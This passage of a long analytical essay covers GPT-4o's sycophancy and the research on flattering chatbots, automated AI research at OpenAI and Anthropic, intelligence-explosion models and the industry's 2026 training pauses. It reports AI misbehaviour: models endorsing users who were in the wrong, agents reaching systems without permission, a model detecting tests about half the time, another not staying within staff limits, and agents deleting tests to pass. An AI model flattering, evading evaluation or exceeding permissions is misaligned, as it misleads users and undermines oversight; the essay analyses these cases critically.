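The protest is good evidence that users can change what a company sells, but it doesn't settle whether the product was good for them. The version they wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but shortly before the GPT-5 launch the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o had in some cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It wanted ChatGPT to help people think through questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" instead of answering them. Willison reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor who studies technology ethics, considers this ethically complicated. A chatbot should be more careful with such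 questions, but people who already depend on its advice can suffer if a company takes it away without warning.

The second removal lasted, with OpenAI (2026) announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. If that percentage refers to all users, it understates the demand, because most of them used the free version and could not choose GPT-4o. Moreover, 0.1 per cent of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in July 2025 would be 700,000. The company said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into later models, which let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept access to it for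 their own software.

### What flattering answers do to people

The attachment to GPT-4o had several causes, and flattery may have been a minor one. To isolate its effect, researchers have to vary how far an answer agrees with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. In a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47 per cent. Reddit's voters can be wrong, but the results were similar when the researchers used other people's judgements as the standard.

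They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table gives the average difference in ratings between people who received flattering answers and those who received critical ones.

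| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, answer in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smaller when people discussed their own lives, but flattery still reduced their willingness to make amends by about 10 per cent. In an additional analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. The flattering answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference.

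Participants preferred the flattering answers, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the AI that gave them somewhat more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to return with similar questions in the experiments that reported a percentage for this. These average effects are modest, but the calculation about raters shows that training can turn a modest preference into a strong habit. Many participants thought they had received good advice, and called the flattering AI "objective", "fair" or "honest".

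Neither a friendly tone nor being told that an AI had written the answers made a significant difference to how much the answers changed people's judgement of the quarrel. This is evidence against treating sycophancy as a matter of style. Users can adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of answers, but a cool answer that wrongly takes their side would probably mislead them just as much as a warm one.

The experiments leave some questions open. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because people often read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making participants more contrite. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been right. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether participants later apologised. They also studied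 only single conversations, and over time people might tire of constant praise, as many did within days of the April update, or come to depend on it.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

Such effects would matter little if few people asked chatbots about personal matters. The main source on how people use ChatGPT is a study by Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used software to sort one message from each by topic, so that no researcher read users' messages.

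Practical guidance, writing and looking up information made up about 77 per cent of conversations. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a training plan for a runner, accounted for roughly 29 per cent, and the other two for about 24 per cent each by the end of the period. In most writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text, usually their own. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2 per cent. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later.

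Relationships and personal reflection accounted for just 1.9 per cent of messages, though at the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, that is still about 50 million a day. An earlier study of online forum posts had ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI, but people who write publicly about their chatbots are probably unusual. The sample also left out people under 18, deleted conversations and users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, which might have removed many intimate messages. Flattery can also matter outside this category, for instance when somebody asks for a verdict on a business plan or an essay.

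The researchers also used each user's next message to estimate satisfaction. Chat, role play and personal reflection did best, with over seven good reactions for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help. Users notice at once when a program doesn't run, but they may be happy for months with comforting but bad advice about a marriage. If a company trained only on immediate reactions, the praise it received would therefore be most misleading where mistakes take longest to appear. The exact ratios deserve little trust, because the researchers estimated satisfaction with the same unreliable method as before.

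### Clicks, requests and reflection

"What users want" can therefore mean what they click on, what they ask for, or what they would endorse on reflection. In most uses of ChatGPT, the three match. A student who asks for an explanation of derivatives gives a clear one a thumbs-up and is still glad of it a month later.

When people ask for judgement, the answer they click on can differ from the one they would want after thinking about it. The writer of a Reddit post, for example, asks whether she was wrong and clicks on the answer that says she wasn't. On reflection she might prefer to have heard the truth while she could still apologise, though the experiments did not ask participants about this, and it would be presumptuous to assume it of everyone. The users who protested in August 2025 publicly asked for something that no count of clicks had predicted. Some of them had presumably thought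 a good deal about why they valued GPT-4o, and a critic who assumes they would give it up if they thought harder may be replacing their wants with his own.

If a product follows people's clicks and gives them something they would reject on reflection, there is a good case for calling it independent of human wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants to be free of that want, and most people would say a dealer does not serve him. OpenAI's designers had written that they did not want sycophancy, and users complained once they recognised it, so for a few days the company supplied hundreds of millions of people with something few would have defended. Flattery could also reinforce itself, because if it makes people trust a chatbot more and return more often, they supply more of the ratings that reward flattery in the next model. That resembles Winner's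 reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to the available means.

The opposite case starts from the fact that a model can learn to flatter only from people who like flattery. If users had given a thumbs-down to every undeserved compliment, the same training would have made GPT-4o blunter. The wish to hear that one was right is also an old and ordinary human want, even if it embarrasses people. When users objected to the result, OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

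The second case is a stronger answer to the claim that wants do not set the course of AI. A product whose behaviour would change if its users liked different things depends on their wants, even when it serves them badly. This does not defend the product, since a drug dealer depends on addicts' wants in the same way. OpenAI chose to give users' quickest reactions so much weight. It could have asked people a week later whether the advice had helped, although that is slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

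## AI systems that do AI research

People at OpenAI did the work behind the GPT-4o update, but by late 2026 AI agents were doing a good deal of the coding and testing behind new models. AI systems doing AI research is the one case in which the work claim, that AI development would continue without human work, could become true. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". People in the industry now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help.

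### What the laboratories report

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also measured how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends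 eight hours on a dead end also adds a workday to the count.

Success rates are more informative. They generally rose between January and July, but somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments than before, though they also had far more computing power. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was still a minimal share. The company says people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.

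Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted in May. The two percentages are compatible because an agent can write nearly all the code for a project that a person leads.

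All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and OpenAI used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded. Both companies want investors to believe that their products are extraordinary. OpenAI did publish one less flattering figure, the number of human interventions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests the abilities of AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A small team studied the company's data on staffing, computing and model performance, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between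 March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. On Anthropic's version of it, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

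The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. METR itself warned that progress may be slower on "messy" tasks, which no program can grade, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

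METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the acceleration by increasing its computing power for training faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, this guess implies that progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, and that AI is responsible for about 40 per cent of Anthropic's present progress. Most of AI's contribution comes from researchers who use it as an assistant, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

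Even 40 per cent may be too high. METR ruled out the computing used to train finished models, but researchers also need computing for the experiments that test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

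labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46 per cent. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once one counts the extra experiments. AI still makes the chips worth buying, so the division of credit is partly a matter of definition, but executives approve the purchase.

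Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of the help they get from AI. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported in October that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, twelve times as much research labour on the same chips would make progress almost four times as fast, which is outside METR's range. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In a review of an earlier survey in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic counted one missing answer as negative.

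In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research examines what an earlier claim of fourfold productivity would literally mean. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings, in each hour. Redwood thought that very unlikely. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the gains shrink partly because people have to review the code, which has become the slowest step. Gwern described the same limit for any process that waits for a human check.

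Outsiders cannot verify most of METR's work, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the findings harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies, though Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the companies give it access to their models. The report is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

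### When research would speed itself up

A better tool can double the pace of research once without starting an explosion, in which research keeps speeding up by itself. For that to happen, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. Economists describe this balance with *r*, the number of times research efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

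Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency here means the amount of research the AI can do on those chips. To double it, the AI needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as it needed for the previous doubling. But the AI is also working twice as fast as it was then, so the time required changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With *r* = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort but only 0.89 times as long. With *r* = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much effort and 1.19 times as long. The boundary is at *r* = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

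| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 9,000 years |

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, the lowest and highest values in the table, with a central estimate of 1.2. Before they founded Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu worked with a colleague to estimate *r* for particular kinds of software, and found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, and nobody has good records of all the effort that went into either, so the evidence doesn't settle even whether *r* is above 1.

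The calculation also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that AI does every task, so no work waits for a human reviewer. It counts a thousand AI researchers as a thousand times as useful as one, even if many of them try the same idea. It keeps *r* constant and sets no limit on how efficient software can become, although every technology has one.

The assumption about experiments probably matters most. If Greenblatt's formula is right and the computing for experiments stays fixed, doubling the AI's research labour raises its effective effort by only 46 per cent. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.22 times as long as the one before, so the process slows down. Research would speed itself up only if *r* were above about 1.8. But more efficient ways to train models also let experiments use less computing. If the computing needed per experiment fell as fast as the AI's research labour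 grew, the original result would hold. How much a company's chips limit an explosion therefore depends on how far its researchers can reduce the computing that experiments need.

### Reasons for doubt, and shorter forecasts

In September 2026, the technologist and novelist Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that no explosion was imminent. He relied partly on OpenAI's figures, which show agents automating short pieces of research. He also expected each gain in AI's ability to speed up research less than the last and to need exponentially more money and computing. He saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

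METR's report six weeks later weakened his last point, at least for Anthropic, but mostly didn't affect the others. METR found no major obstacle in methods, computing or data to further progress over the next twelve months. It said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't exclude one, because the AI's ability to deal with the difficulty could grow faster than the difficulty itself. With *r* = 1.2, for example, every doubling needs 78 per cent more effort than the one before,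 and research still speeds up.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it will not. He compares AI research with mathematics and competitive programming, in which models went from worse than most people to better than the best in a few years. In each field, a computer can check the answers and the model can practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. This is an estimate of activity, like OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays. A chess program can finish a practice game in a second, but testing a new way to train large models may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and producing more proposals doesn't increase the number of chips available to test them.

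Many forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward after METR's report. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes a revision by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a warning by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks it less likely than not that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. He also wonders why anyone needed METR's report before believing what the companies had been saying for months. The report is a better reason to revise a forecast than the companies' statements, because METR saw results for models nobody outside Anthropic had seen. Those results covered only one company and about one year.

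### "It's going to happen"

The economist and blogger Smith (2026) argues in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, published on 20 November, that this debate has little practical importance. He writes that "if an intelligence explosion is possible, it's going to happen", and that slowing AI down would only postpone it. If progress ran at half speed, for example, an explosion due in 2032 might come in 2037. Preventing it would require stopping AI progress completely, which Smith is sure people can't do. He quotes the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first.

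This is a narrower version of the steering claim than Vinge's, since Smith thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough. It resembles Bostrom's completion conjecture, but Bostrom set no date, while Smith's argument depends on the delay being short, and he mentions two to five years. For someone who expects a catastrophe, five more years of life for eight billion people is already a great deal, and human researchers could also use that time to work on the problem at a speed they can follow. Smith doubts that this work would help, because during an explosion the AI would be far ahead of human researchers and would decide its own alignment, but that is a reason to do as much of the work as possible beforehand.

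Smith also assumes that an explosion starts at a fixed level of ability. In the calculation with *r*, it also requires people to assign a capable system to AI research, remove the human checks and give it enough chips for experiments. Governments could restrict these uses while other AI progress continued, though they might find it hard to tell an experiment from ordinary training. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider limits on computing for research. Smith may be right that rival states would never agree to such limits, but then politics would make the explosion inevitable, and he offers little evidence about politics beyond Vinge's sentence.

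His other argument is stronger. He points out that in about three years models went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that mathematicians cannot solve, and that nobody counts this as an explosion. If steady progress continues, AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even without an explosion. A government that prepares only for a sudden explosion could therefore be unprepared for steady progress that leads to the same result.

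### Goals without workers

If AI agents took over all the research at one company, people would still have to give them a goal, such as a higher score on Anthropic's index or a cheaper model. Investors would still have to pay for the chips and electricity, and the board would decide how much to spend. Chip makers could refuse to sell, governments could forbid them to, and the company could switch the agents off, as OpenAI did in July when it temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

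The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems improve themselves fully. In the second future, the goals of AI research would still come from people, but from fewer of them. The 9,900 or more people a company no longer needs couldn't object to a project, refuse to work on it or warn the public about it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about governments that no longer need soldiers.

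The remaining people might also lose the ability to judge what they approve. Anthropic's reviewers are already its slowest step, so the company could speed up by letting Claude review the code it writes. An executive judging whether the next model was safe would then be relying on the system that built it. In "advanced chess", people who merely approved a program's moves eventually made the play worse. A research director in that position might keep all their formal powers but have little idea how to use them.

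The goals that agents work toward may also not reflect what people want from AI. Agents can improve whatever a computer can grade thousands of times a night, which is why METR limited its main finding to well-specified tasks. If executives let the agents work on what they do best, research on programming scores may advance faster than research on whether advice is good for people, even if nobody chose that priority. OpenAI hopes to use automated researchers for alignment too, but says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and can't assume that safety research will keep pace.

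Automated research could also make the system claim evidence for the steering claim, though the two are otherwise separate. If an agent that deletes tests to make a program pass also wrote the exercises and grading for its successor, it could pass on aims that nobody gave it, and the successor might hide them. According to the published figures, agents still need frequent human help, so this risk applies more to what the companies are trying to build than to what they have now.

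Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds meant to give warning before research reaches that stage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its main report that Anthropic had also crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised an analysis of Anthropic's position within weeks. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed its thresholds. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants mandatory safety rules for the whole industry.

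## The training pauses of 2026 and the calls to slow down

Pachocki had also signed a milder request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July, has the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jared Kaplan, whose team published the early research on scaling laws. "The frontier" is the industry's term for the most advanced models. The signatories warn that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the industry's pace deliberately, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

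They say that the world lacks such tools today, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is a version of the steering claim made by people who work on AI, but they present the lack of control as something people can fix. Over the following months, several companies slowed parts of their own work without waiting for the tools.

### From August to December

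In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises graded tasks, for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It did so because its agents had reached computer systems they had no permission to use and its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was very good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, calls pausing the training an expensive decision of a kind that AI companies almost never take. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

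On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the industry seemed "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and may not overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because the companies had made no formal agreement. Two weeks later, OpenAI began to release Astra. According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested the model had told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, partly because about half the time it detected that it was being tested.

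On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time for alignment work. He proposed three steps, which he later summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace together. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

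Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed with Amodei, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

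President Trump refused to slow AI development. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing also rejected the appeal to slow down and called it fearmongering. Trump's refusal counts against the view that humans can't control the pace of AI, since he spoke of the pace as a policy he could change and had decided not to.

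OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time more completely, suspending the training, testing and much of the internal use of its most capable models while it improved its security. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and announced the restart on 23 October (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems (NDTV, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*).

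During the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits staff set. But Mowshowitz records in *AI #196* that the company had released Astra 6.2 and a companion model by late November. Shelving one model therefore delayed the series by weeks.

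Governments took two steps at about the same time, neither of which limits how fast anyone may develop AI. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China about AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it.

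On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may be, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

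In early December OpenAI was training again, and Anthropic's delay had at least several weeks left. Amodei said he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

### Two laboratories

Most of these executives said they wanted a slower pace, and they may have meant it. Rodriguez explains that they could keep racing anyway because every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

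A game between two laboratories makes the reasoning exact. Each laboratory either holds back or races. In each pair of numbers, the first is how much Laboratory A values the outcome and the second is how much Laboratory B does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back together. Game theorists call this collective-action problem the prisoner's dilemma.

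Now suppose an enforced agreement takes 2 points from any laboratory that races, for instance through a fine. If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 2 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for holding back and 0 for racing. Each laboratory does better by holding back, whatever the other does, though neither has changed its goals. So even if a laboratory is right that it would lose by slowing down alone, it doesn't follow that nobody can slow the race.

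### Inspectors, rivals and the value of winning

An agreement works only if somebody notices when a company breaks it. If the penalty for racing is 2 points and inspectors catch a racing laboratory with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*. This must exceed the 1 point a laboratory gains by racing, so inspectors must catch more than half the offenders. OpenAI says it currently decides on safety measures without knowing its rivals' standards. Evaluators inside each company could provide this information, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the laboratories have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators in order to protect trade secrets.

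The parties would also have to agree on how to measure progress. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, the scaling laws' measure of prediction error. Under Kaplan's formula, going from one petaflop-day of computing to ten cuts perplexity from about 14.3 to 10.7. Perplexity is simple to calculate, but the result depends on which text the examiner chooses. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the abilities people fear.

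An agreement to slow down is also more likely to fail the more companies it includes. If each of ten laboratories is 95 per cent likely to keep an agreement, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60 per cent. Some laboratories are in China, where American law doesn't apply. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that restrictions by single companies or countries will be hard to maintain until the United States, China and the main laboratories negotiate together. He said each party will slow down only if it believes the others will too.

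His remark fits a slightly different game, in which racing alone is worth only 2.5 because the winner might lose control of what it builds. A laboratory then does best to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5) and to race if its rival races (2 against 1). The two laboratories can both hold back without a penalty if they have good reason to trust each other. If executives believe their own warnings, their situation may be closer to this game than to the prisoner's dilemma.

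But an executive can believe the warnings and still refuse to stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a leader who thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if her company builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By her estimate, letting the rival build it instead would lower the chance of a good outcome by up to 20 percentage points. The rival's leader may believe the same about his company, and they can't both be right. Fines may have little effect on people who race for this reason, because they think they are protecting everyone.

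Automated research could also raise the reward for racing. Rodriguez points out that a month's pause today puts a company about a month behind, but a rival whose AI did all its research might make several months' progress in that time. Suppose racing alone is then worth 7 instead of 4. After a penalty of 2 it is still worth 5, more than the 3 for holding back, so an agreement that works today would fail. This is a reason to make an agreement early, before the reward for racing grows.

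OpenAI held back alone twice, although the first table, taken literally, implies that no laboratory ever would. The numbers must be different for a short pause. A company that trains a powerful model on insecure computers risks theft, lawsuits and the loss of its customers' trust, so a few weeks of repairs may well be in its own interest. A year-long pause is much less likely to be.

### Eleven days and six weeks

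The pauses may show that people control the pace of AI development, because training stopped when executives ordered it to and restarted only when they gave another order. But the pauses may also show how little control people have, because OpenAI's lasted only 11 days and Anthropic has so far announced only six weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though in September he had hoped for a year or two. The rest of the industry did not stop. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

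A short pause is by itself poor evidence of weak control. A train driver who stops for a minute has the same command of the brakes as one who stops for an hour. It would be evidence of weak control if a company had wanted to stay paused and couldn't. That didn't happen in the September pause, because OpenAI restarted after making the repairs it thought necessary. But nobody knows whether it would have stayed paused for six months if the repairs had taken that long. There is some reason to doubt it, because in 2025, as Rodriguez notes, OpenAI added to its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection.

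So the steering claim is false for a single company over a few weeks, but the events of 2026 did not test whether it holds for the whole industry over a year. Anthropic may provide a harder test of the claim in January. If its security is still not good enough and its rivals have moved ahead, Amodei will have to choose between keeping to his standard and keeping his company competitive.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

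Some people suspect that Anthropic's delay is mainly publicity. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, which listed the delay among the risks to investors. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products, including two models it released on 9 November.

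The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real, as the blog post concedes, because a company can face legal action for a false statement to investors. It doesn't show how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its chips for the later stages anyway. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to work such as security and safety and was moving more than 100 others. These figures come from Anthropic, but if they are accurate, the company gave up something valuable.

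Some critics also suspect that established companies want regulation to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that complicated rules would let companies with many lawyers write the law to suit themselves. He adds that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. These are good reasons to look closely at who drafts a law and who can appeal against a regulator's decision, but they don't show that slowing down is impossible. Even if Anthropic timed its delay to please investors, which would be a poor motive, people at Anthropic would still have chosen the pace.

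Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In his second essay he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. The limit on self-improvement might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

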